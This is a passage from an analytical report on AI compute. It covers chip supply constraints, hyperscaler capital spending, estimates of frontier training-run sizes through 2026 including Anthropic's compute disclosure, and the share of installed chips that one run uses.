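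The product of 3.1 for 2025 is higher than Epoch AI's figure of 2.7-fold growth in additions, measured in H100e. One reason is that the performance measure here multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a fast 4-bit mode can raise a chip's score but not its H100e count. At Epoch AI's price of $43,000, the GB300's score implies almost four times an H100's performance, but the chip counts as only 2.5 H100e. Dividing 2.7 by the growth in spending suggests that 8-bit performance per dollar rose about 1.7-fold in 2025. Over a longer period, Epoch AI uses a gain of roughly 30% a year.

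If spending grows by 70% a year, as recent capital spending has, and performance per dollar grows by 49%, additions to capacity grow 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). If performance per dollar grows by only 30%, they grow 2.2-fold. Slower spending growth would therefore slow the growth in additions, unless a new generation of chips arrived at the same time.

### How an AI chip is made

Spending more yields more chips only if factories can produce them, and making a leading AI chip requires three components that come from very few suppliers. Epoch AI describes the production steps in the methodology for its chip component data.

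Production begins at TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC forms circuits on 12-inch silicon discs called logic wafers, using two recent generations of manufacturing technology called the 3- and 5-nanometre processes. A finished wafer costs about $17,500 to $20,000. TSMC tests each wafer and cuts it into dozens of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that perform the arithmetic.

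Meanwhile SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that hold the model's parameters.

TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory stacks in a process called advanced packaging, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Its version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin silicon layer with very fine wiring. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks, and a failure during packaging can ruin both the logic die and the expensive memory.

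TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip, and packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Most chips sold in the second quarter therefore use packaging capacity and memory from the first quarter. A component shortage appears in sales figures a few months later, and in the installed base after that.

### What limited production in 2025

Packaging and memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while logic dies were a weaker constraint. Epoch AI multiplied the components in each chip by the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon produced, and compared the totals with world supply. The four designers used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but about 12% of advanced logic.

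AI chips already used more than 90% of this memory and packaging, so their designers could hardly get more by outbidding other industries. Increasing the supply required building new factories and production lines, which takes much longer than raising a bid. The high share does not by itself prove a shortage, since almost nobody else uses these components. Designers could get more logic wafers by outbidding other industries, because phones, personal computers and networking equipment use the same wafers.

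According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the tightest constraint from late 2024 to early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded CoWoS capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%. The capacity figures come from industry analysts because TSMC does not publish its own.

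By then memory had become the bottleneck. New chips carry much more of it, with 288 gigabytes in Nvidia's B300 compared with 141 in the H200. US export controls had freed some supply by ending most HBM sales to China, but the four designers used that too, consuming nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

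### What limits growth in late 2026

Memory has remained the best-documented limit. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027, with all three suppliers effectively sold out. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines for them. Demand for memory has also grown faster than demand for arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the combined memory speed of the AI chips shipped grew 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, much faster than their total H100e.

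The supply of logic wafers is likely to tighten too. Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, whereas Hopper and Blackwell used the older 5-nanometre family. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 were already on 3 nanometres, so most leading designers will compete for the same wafers. As AI chips take a larger share of 3-nanometre output, outbidding phone makers will become a less effective way to get more wafers.

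Packaging capacity is still expanding, but more slowly. Analysts expected TSMC to reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If we take the midpoints of these ranges and assume steady expansion within each year, average capacity doubled in 2025 and would grow about 1.6-fold in 2026. For additions to grow 2.5-fold in 2026, each packaged wafer would have to provide roughly 1.6 times as much computing power as in 2025. Much of the growth in 2026 therefore depends on faster chips, which makes the timing of Rubin important.

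Finished chips also need electricity and a building. A B300 draws up to 1,400 watts, or about 550 watts per H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that the other equipment in a data centre roughly doubles that. If the 33 million H100e added in the example above were all B300s, they would need about 37 gigawatts. A mix that included B200s and TPU v7s, which use less power per H100e, would need somewhat less. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power use of all AI computing at tens of gigawatts, similar to New York state's.

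Adding another 83 million H100e in 2027 would require over 90 gigawatts at the B300's efficiency. Newer chips should reduce this, but efficiency would have to improve 2.5-fold in one year to keep the amount of new power needed each year from rising.

Data centre construction cannot respond quickly to a change in demand. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so sites of that size opening in late 2026 broke ground around the end of 2024. Companies must decide now on the largest sites for 2028, before they know how many chips they will be able to buy.

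Some direct evidence suggests that buildings or power already hold back installation. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) attributes the cut to delayed "third party capacity deliveries", so Microsoft had money it could not spend on schedule. However, the cut was only 3%, and it is unclear from that phrase whether the suppliers lacked power, buildings or equipment. According to Epoch AI, rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which indicates that demand exceeded supply but not which input was scarce.

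### Capital spending and its financing

Most of the money for new AI chips comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which operate very large data centres and are often called hyperscalers. Their capital expenditure (capex) pays for chips and for the land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment the chips need. It also includes things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so it is only a rough guide to spending on chips.

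Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows total spending rising 56% from $154 billion in 2023 to $241 billion in 2024, then 73% to $416 billion in 2025. It puts 2026 at $777 billion, a further 87% increase. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In October they planned to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, up from about $640 billion in January.

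The four companies had spent $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans leave $205–225 billion for the last quarter, about what they spent in the third. Spending rose 22% between the second and third quarters, so this would be a pause in growth. However, the companies raised their plans during the year and may exceed them.

The five hyperscalers' capex grew by about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, according to trends Epoch AI fitted to their accounts. Their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, grew by 23% a year. If these trends continue, capex will exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies as a group would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing capex.

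The date could shift by about a quarter either way, depending on which quarters the fit includes and whether it adjusts for seasonal sales. It also varies widely between companies. On the same trends, Oracle had already crossed by the time of the analysis and Amazon was about to. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

Amazon's accounts illustrate the crossing. Its operating cash flow rose by 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reported, but its free cash flow, which is what remains after capex, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion. All five companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its years of use, even though the companies pay for it upfront.

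Hyperscalers have turned to outside finance, including debt, new shares and large leases, according to FactSet (2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Chip suppliers now also help arrange finance for their customers. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. CRN puts the first part, a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic, at $35 billion. At the same cost per gigawatt, the whole plan would take about $700 billion.

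### Will additions keep growing?

Demand in late 2026 supports continued growth. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and related hardware reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, up 221% from a year earlier, and the company expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter. According to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the AI business might double in 2027. Customers are also spending more on compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

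Broadcom still forecasts slower growth than in 2026. Part of its current growth comes from customers choosing custom chips over Nvidia's, so its forecast is weaker evidence about the world total than about Broadcom.

The main reason to expect a slowdown is the amount of money already being spent. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that total AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. Another few years of 70% growth would require AI to raise economic output substantially, and keeping pace with training runs would require an even larger increase. Financial analysts do not expect such growth. Their consensus forecast, as shown by Vanguard, is for hyperscaler capex to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Such forecasts have recently been too low. According to figures cited by The Next Web, the consensus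 for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

Even so, we can calculate what flat spending would do to the stock of chips by assuming that chip spending follows the consensus for capex. The calculation starts from a stock of 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, with 33 million added that year. The result depends on how quickly performance per dollar improves.

| Year | Forecast capex | Growth of stock if performance per dollar rises 49% a year | Growth of stock if it rises 30% a year |
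|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.3× | 2.2× |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.9× | 1.8× |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6× | 1.5× |

The stock would still reach roughly 450 million to 650 million H100e by the end of 2030, about ten times its size at the end of 2026. Better chips would provide nearly all the growth in additions after 2027, so a delayed chip generation or a memory shortage that raised prices would matter more than it does while spending is rising. Chips from 2026 and earlier would make up 8% to 12% of the 2030 total, so retiring them all would change these figures little.

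## How much compute a frontier training run uses

Developers publish even less about their training runs than chip designers do about their sales. The best-known public estimate for a very large run is about 5e26 FLOP, for a model released in 2025. Guesses for the largest runs of 2026 range from slightly below that to about twice as much. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models had taken less compute than outsiders thought. The disclosure casts doubt on whether training compute kept growing 5-fold a year into 2026, but much less doubt on the growth up to 2025.

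### What belongs to a run

Analysts usually count only the final training run, but it can be unclear what that run includes. Epoch AI counts pretraining and the training of any existing model that the developer built on. It records fine-tuning (further training of a finished model in a separate phase) in another column, and relies largely on the developer's description to decide which training counts as fine-tuning. A developer that calls a long reinforcement-learning stage "fine-tuning" could therefore have a smaller recorded run than one that did the same work under another name.

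Failed attempts cause a similar problem. Suppose a run occupies its chips for 100 days, including ten days of work that a fault destroys and the developer has to repeat. An estimate based on chips and days includes the lost work, unless the assumed utilisation already allows for it. An estimate based on parameters and tokens leaves it out, because it counts only the tokens used to train the finished model.

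Developers also resume pretraining on models they have already released. If the first version took 3e26 FLOP and the developer then added 1e26, the second version's total is 4e26 under Epoch AI's rule. Adding the two versions' totals would give 7e26, although the chips performed only 4e26. When a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation, counting only the small model's own operations undercounts the compute because it omits the work of training the larger one.

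### How outsiders estimate it

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time, and the other multiplies the model's parameters by its training tokens. Epoch AI illustrates the second with *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The paper's model was trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. Adding up the operations in every layer gives 3.1e8 FLOP per token. Tripling that to include the operations that adjust the parameters, and multiplying by the number of tokens, gives about 7e18 FLOP.

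The shortcut of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 9.6e18 FLOP for the same model, which is over a third too high. About 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in lookup tables, which involve no multiplication. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8e18 FLOP. These tables make up a much smaller part of a modern model, so the shortcut is more accurate there, but it depends on the developer disclosing the number of parameters and tokens.

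When a developer discloses neither its hardware nor its data, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, combines the estimates across benchmarks, and checks the result against what it knows about the developer's chips.

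This method assumes that the undisclosed model achieved about as much performance per unit of compute as the models used to draw the curve. For leading models of 2024, Epoch AI restricted the comparison to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. A developer with unusually good methods would still get high scores from a modest training run, and the estimate would be too high.

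Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three reliability classes, each with a 90% interval. The last column converts the error into months of growth at a rate of 5x per year.

| Class | Error in either direction | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 8 months |
| Likely | 10× | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31× | 26 months |

Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4, which it classes as "speculative", relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Errors in such estimates make it hard to say which of two models took more compute. They affect the estimated growth rate less, because errors for individual models partly cancel, and an error that multiplied every estimate by the same factor would leave the rate unchanged.

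### The trend and the largest known runs

Epoch AI measures growth at the frontier using the language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against publication date. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports growth of 4.8 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1 to 5.6, based on 42 models released since 2020. The dashboard rounds this to 5, and 4 to 6 is a fair range.

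The dashboard also shows total growth of about 10,000-fold along the trend line. At 5 times a year, growth of that size takes 5.7 years, so a trend line starting in early 2020 would reach it in late 2025. The figure therefore mostly covers growth before 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP. That is roughly 70 million times the compute of the 2017 transformer. The figure is physically plausible. Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and that many chips as fast as the H100 would finish the work in about 73 days with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. They would need longer if much of the training was reinforcement learning, which uses the chips less efficiently. Even a threefold error in the estimate would put the true value anywhere between 1.7e26 and 1.5e27 FLOP.

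A larger figure appeared in 2026 for Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the model, speculates that Anthropic used about 1e27 FLOP. It infers this from Anthropic's available computing capacity, which is weak evidence because a developer need not devote its spare capacity to one run. The analysis also came out before Anthropic's December disclosure.

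If training runs had grown 5-fold a year from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, the largest would have reached 1.7e27 by April 2026 and almost 5e27 by December. No public estimate for a completed run comes near 5e27. Part of the gap may come from starting at Grok 4, which was exceptionally large for its date, while the fitted line passes through the middle of the leading group.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

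Training compute has grown because developers use more chips, run them for longer, and replace them with faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor, using leading models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

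Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. For example, the logarithm of 1.69 is about 41% of that sum. The table's rates multiply to growth of only 3.6 times a year, whereas Epoch AI found that the compute of the same group of models grew 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since many models have an estimate for one factor but not for the others. Among models with estimates for all three, the product grew 4.3 times a year.

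Utilisation may have improved by a further 10% a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models, and its interval includes no improvement. Increases in the number of chips contributed 48% of growth among the five largest models and 40% among the ten largest, so the companies with the largest runs have apparently relied more on buying or renting additional chips.

Unlike the other two factors, longer runs require no new hardware, but there is a limit to how long a run can be. A developer can increase its number of chips tenfold over several years and keep them all working, but a six-month run made ten times longer would take five years to produce a model.

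Using only models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5. In another projection, it estimated that runs would reach a full year in March 2029. It gives two 90% intervals for that date, February 2028 to November 2030 and 2026 to 2036. The wider one seems more realistic because only 19 models had usable data on both compute and duration.

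If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow as fast as the combined speed of the chips used for each run. Dividing the growth in compute (5x a year) by the growth in run length (1.4x a year) puts that rate at 3.6x a year. Epoch AI's direct fit gives 3.2x, with an interval of 2.3x to 4.3x, and multiplying the table's trends for chip numbers and chip speed gives 2.4x. The data are too sparse to choose between these figures, but all of them are well below 5x.

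### Why a run has a best length

A company might stop lengthening its training runs long before they reach a year. If it wants to release a model on a fixed date, starting earlier gives the chips more time. But the company must then begin with older chips and less efficient training methods, and may have to keep them until the end.

Let *D* be the length of the run in years. Let *g* be the combined rate at which chips and methods improve, expressed as a natural logarithm. Each extra year of training means starting with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^*g*. Counting operations as more valuable when the methods are better, the useful compute of the run is proportional to

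***D* × e^(−*gD*)**

The first term rises as the run gets longer, and the second falls. Adding one day to a run of length *D* increases the training time by a fraction proportional to 1/*D*, while starting one day earlier makes the chips and methods worse by a fraction proportional to *g*. The useful compute is greatest when the two fractions are equal:

**best length = 1 ÷ *g***

Epoch AI assumes that each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result 3-fold, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance. So *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. With uncertainty in both rates, the 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

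The curve is quite flat near its peak, as a few values of the formula show.

| Length of run | Useful compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A company that stops after six months therefore loses only about 6% of the useful compute and can start its next model much sooner. That is probably worth it when rivals release models every few months, so 8.6 months is better treated as a rough upper limit than as a target.

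The result depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. The best run length is about a year if they improve 2-fold a year, and under six months if they improve 6-fold. Hardware matters less, and replacing the 1.35 hardware figure with the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025 shortens the best run only to 8.0 months.

Growing budgets could shorten the best run length further. A developer whose budget doubles every year can afford twice as many chips by starting a year later, and including this budget growth in *g* reduces the best length to 5.7 months. Epoch AI's latest calculation leaves this effect out because engineers can add newly bought chips to a run that has already begun. A developer that adopts better algorithms partway through, or resumes pretraining from an old model, also loses less by starting early than the formula assumes,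 which makes longer runs more worthwhile.

If Epoch AI's trend continues, frontier training runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. At the trend's growth rate of 1.4 times a year, runs would last about seven and a half months at the end of 2026. The projection that reaches a full year in 2029 implies only about five months at the end of 2026. Under either projection, longer runs can add little more to the growth of training compute in the last years of the decade, unless developers accept runs well beyond the best length.

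### Anthropic's disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used less than 1e26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan published the essay on 4 December 2026 in response to an OpenAI proposal that laboratories use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, to limit how fast they advance. The essay also included Anthropic's record of pretraining loss.

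*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, made the same statement on social media and added that many of the models used far less. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The figure is therefore not low because Anthropic left out a large part of the training.

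If the figures are taken at face value, a typical Claude model of 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4 a year earlier. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks that a developer with no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in a single run.

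Anthropic knows the size of its own runs, so its statement is better evidence than any outside estimate. But the statement gives no figure for any one model, and "most" allows for a few that were much larger. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the disclosure. California and New York use 1e26 FLOP as a threshold in their laws on frontier AI, and since June 2026 Anthropic has urged a lower threshold of 1e25 for large developers. Disclosing that capable models fall below the existing threshold supports that case, but Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the claim, since outside evaluators have examined its training compute.

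### Which Claude models were larger

Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes estimates of the size of AI models, answered backslashN that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models exceeding 1e26. Anthropic's Opus models are smaller than Mythos and Fable. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below 1e26, while Mythos and Fable, and probably the later Opus 5.5, were above it.

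Nesov also revised an earlier guess about the Opus 4 models, which was based partly on token prices. A token's price, an assumed profit margin and an assumed utilisation during inference together imply how many parameters the model can use per token. Lower utilisation makes each token more expensive to produce, so the model must be smaller to earn the same margin. Nesov had assumed utilisation of 0.6 to 0.7 and now suggests about 0.4. The compute figures below follow from Nesov's other numbers and the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

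| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0e26 FLOP | 7.3e25 FLOP |
| Arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips | about 50,000 H100s | about 25,000 H100s |

Two fairly modest changes, a model about 30% smaller and half as many tokens per parameter, reduce the estimate by a factor of four. The hardware method gives the same reduction, because half as many chips at half the speed do a quarter of the work in the same time. Neither result confirms the revised numbers, since Nesov chose them to fit under Anthropic's limit and other combinations would also fit.

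Nesov considers 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic as a possible figure for Fable 5.0. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next, larger model to January 2027, and that model might take about 1.5e27. Nesov had previously expected a frontier model of 2027 to take 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, so this guess too has fallen by a factor of four. The 1.5e27 figure covers only the initial pretraining, and later stages would add to it.

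If Mythos and Fable share a pretrained model, Nesov's estimate of 3e26 for Fable conflicts with the earlier speculation of 1e27 for Mythos. They may share one, since Anthropic's chart shows the same pretraining loss, 0.250, for Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The lower figure looks somewhat more likely after the disclosure, because the higher one was inferred from available capacity, and the same kind of inference had produced overestimates for other Claude models.

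### Better methods in place of larger runs

Developers can improve a model without a larger training run by using compute more efficiently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 1e26 FLOP can do what previously took 3e26. Nesov believes that the methods Anthropic adopted in 2026 made training about three times as efficient, which would reduce the compute needed for a model like Fable 5.0 to 1e26 FLOP.

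On Anthropic's loss chart, Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has a pretraining loss of 0.243, compared with 0.250 for Mythos Preview five months earlier. Its loss is lower even though Opus models start from a smaller pretrained model than their Fable contemporaries. The obvious explanation is that Opus 5.5 used a smaller run with better methods, though Anthropic has not published the compute for either model.

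Reinforcement learning is another way to improve a model without repeating its pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 scored 137, despite a clearly lower loss of 0.876. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the length of tasks that AI can complete, argues from similar evidence that reinforcement learning produced about two years' worth of ordinary progress using only a fraction of total training compute. But the easiest gains from a new technique tend to come first, and the essay predicts a slowdown in 2026 and 2027.

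Writers disagree about how much of total progress comes from algorithms. If training runs grow 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, useful compute grows 15-fold, and algorithms account for about 41% of that growth on a log scale. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess of 60% to 80%. Even 60% would require algorithms to improve about 11-fold a year if runs grew 5-fold, so the guess is easier to reconcile with slower growth in runs.

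*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more sceptical. It argues that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably made training less than 10 times as efficient, which is at most 1.33 times a year over eight years. The remaining progress would have to come from elsewhere, such as better data. A developer that depends on better data may have to use a lot of compute to produce it, even if the final training run stays small.

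### METR's evidence on training compute

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing records of training compute and model performance and interviewing about 15 employees. No other outsider that has published on the question has seen as much of Anthropic's internal data.

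This finding is about acceleration, so if Anthropic's training compute kept growing at its old rate, it could still have driven much of the underlying progress without causing any of the speed-up. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states in its opening that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning closely.

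Before METR's visit, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the sudden improvement with Mythos might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not repeat. By Nesov's numbers, a 3e26 run would use about 4 times as much compute as the Opus 4 models, and a 1e27 run would use 14 times as much. Todd's explanation therefore remains possible for Mythos, but METR's conclusion weighs against it as an explanation of Anthropic's progress over the whole year.

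OpenAI's data show an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

More compute alone could hardly make the loss fall seven times as fast. If each 5-fold increase in compute reduces the loss by roughly the same amount, compute would have to grow by 5⁷, or about 78,000 times, in a year. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the acceleration, because OpenAI made little progress in pretraining between GPT-4o and o3, so a return to larger pretraining runs would have looked like an acceleration. Still, most of the change is hard to explain without better algorithms or data.

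Compute may contribute by another route. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the model used there, software progress is proportional to

**labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by 37%. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more research compute as AI made its staff more productive, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. The extra chips run experiments instead of the final training, so this does not contradict what METR says about training runs.

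Anthropic's spending fits that account. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Spending rose 90-fold over that period, while most of the models Anthropic released were trained with less than 1e26 FLOP. Inference for customers must account for much of the money, but Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, citing experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

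Kaplan's suggestion that runs could stay below 1e26 indefinitely is more doubtful, because better methods make large runs more productive too. To keep up with a rival that increased its runs 5-fold a year, a developer that kept its runs at 1e26 would need an efficiency advantage that also grew 5-fold a year. It might manage that for a while by keeping its methods secret, or its rivals might choose to use their chips for something else. Anthropic plans to build a model larger than Fable, which suggests that it still sees a use for bigger runs.

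### How far the 5× trend extends

The disclosure changes the estimated historical trend only slightly. Suppose Epoch AI's estimates were accurate in 2020 but four times too high by 2026, the same error as in Nesov's guess about Opus 4. If the error grew steadily over those six years, correcting it would reduce estimated growth from 5 times a year to about 4, which is still at the bottom of the usual range. This assumes that analysts overestimated every developer's compute as badly as Nesov overestimated Anthropic's. A separate analysis cited in *METR Time Horizons* found historical growth of 3 to 4 times a year, close to the corrected figure.

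The trend describes the largest training runs rather than the most capable models. Claude training runs that used less than 1e26 FLOP are not among the five largest, however well the models perform, so they are little evidence of how large the other runs were. xAI, Google or OpenAI may have carried out larger runs in 2026 without publishing the details.

There is little evidence that 5-fold annual growth has continued in 2026. Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5e26 FLOP. If Mythos, from April 2026, took 1e27, the largest estimated run grew at a rate of about 2.5 times a year. If Mythos took only 3e26, the largest estimated run did not grow at all in those nine months. Anthropic's next model could plausibly date from July 2027, if its training run starts in January and lasts six months. Nesov's figure for that model is 1.5e27, about an eighth of what the trend from Grok 4 projects for that date.

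These comparisons mix companies, estimation methods and perhaps 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so they cannot establish a new growth rate. They do limit which run sizes are reasonable to assume at the end of 2026. A public estimate supports a run of 5e26 FLOP, while 1e27 is speculative and 5e27 comes only from extending the old trend.

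## What fraction of the installed base one run takes

A training run of 5e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would need under 1% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The same run would use nearly three-quarters of a data centre that has 200,000 H100s. A run's share therefore depends on which group of chips it is measured against, and on whether the comparison is between chips or operations.

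### Chip share and yearly share

A run's chip share is the fraction of a group of chips that it occupies while it lasts. Its yearly share is the fraction of all the operations the same group could perform in a year. If the run and the rest of the group achieve the same utilisation, the two are related by

**yearly share = chip share × length of the run in days ÷ 365**

At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs about 3.4e21 FLOP in 100 days. A 100-day run of 5e26 FLOP therefore needs about 146,000 H100s. The table compares runs of different lengths with the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and installation.

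| Length of a 5e26 FLOP run | H100s occupied | Chip share | Yearly share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 293,000 | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| 100 days | 146,000 | 0.9% | 0.25% |
| 200 days | 73,000 | 0.5% | 0.25% |

Chip share matters for whether a developer can gather enough chips at once, and yearly share for how much other work the run displaces. Yearly share doesn't depend on how long the run takes, but it is a little higher if it accounts for growth in the chip stock during the year. A stock that triples over a year averages about 61% of its final size, so the run would take 0.4% of what the world's working chips could have done in 2025.

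Both shares depend on assumptions about how the run used its chips. With 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the run would need half as many chips. Reinforcement learning increases the number needed. If half the operations ran at 10% utilisation, the run would occupy an average of 366,000 chips for 100 days, or 2.3% of the world total.

### The world, the developer and the data centre

The next table compares 100-day training runs with the installed capacity of the world, two developers' fleets, and one data centre. The fleet figures are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, and the data centre is Colossus as it stood in March 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

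| Run | H100s for 100 days | World (16 million H100e) | OpenAI's fleet (1.74 million) | SpaceXAI's fleet (0.64 million) | Data centre (0.2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP | 29,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| 5e26 FLOP | 146,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 23% | 73% |
| 1e27 FLOP | 293,000 | 1.8% | 17% | 46% | Too large |

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below the first row, since Kaplan put them under 1e26 FLOP.

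The date of the comparison matters as much as the group because the stock grows quickly. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and must have trained it on chips available earlier that year. Assuming chips start working one quarter after they are sold, the chips working at the end of March 2025 were those sold by the end of 2024, or about 6.7 million H100e. The run's share of those chips was about 2.2%, more than twice its share of the stock at the end of 2025.

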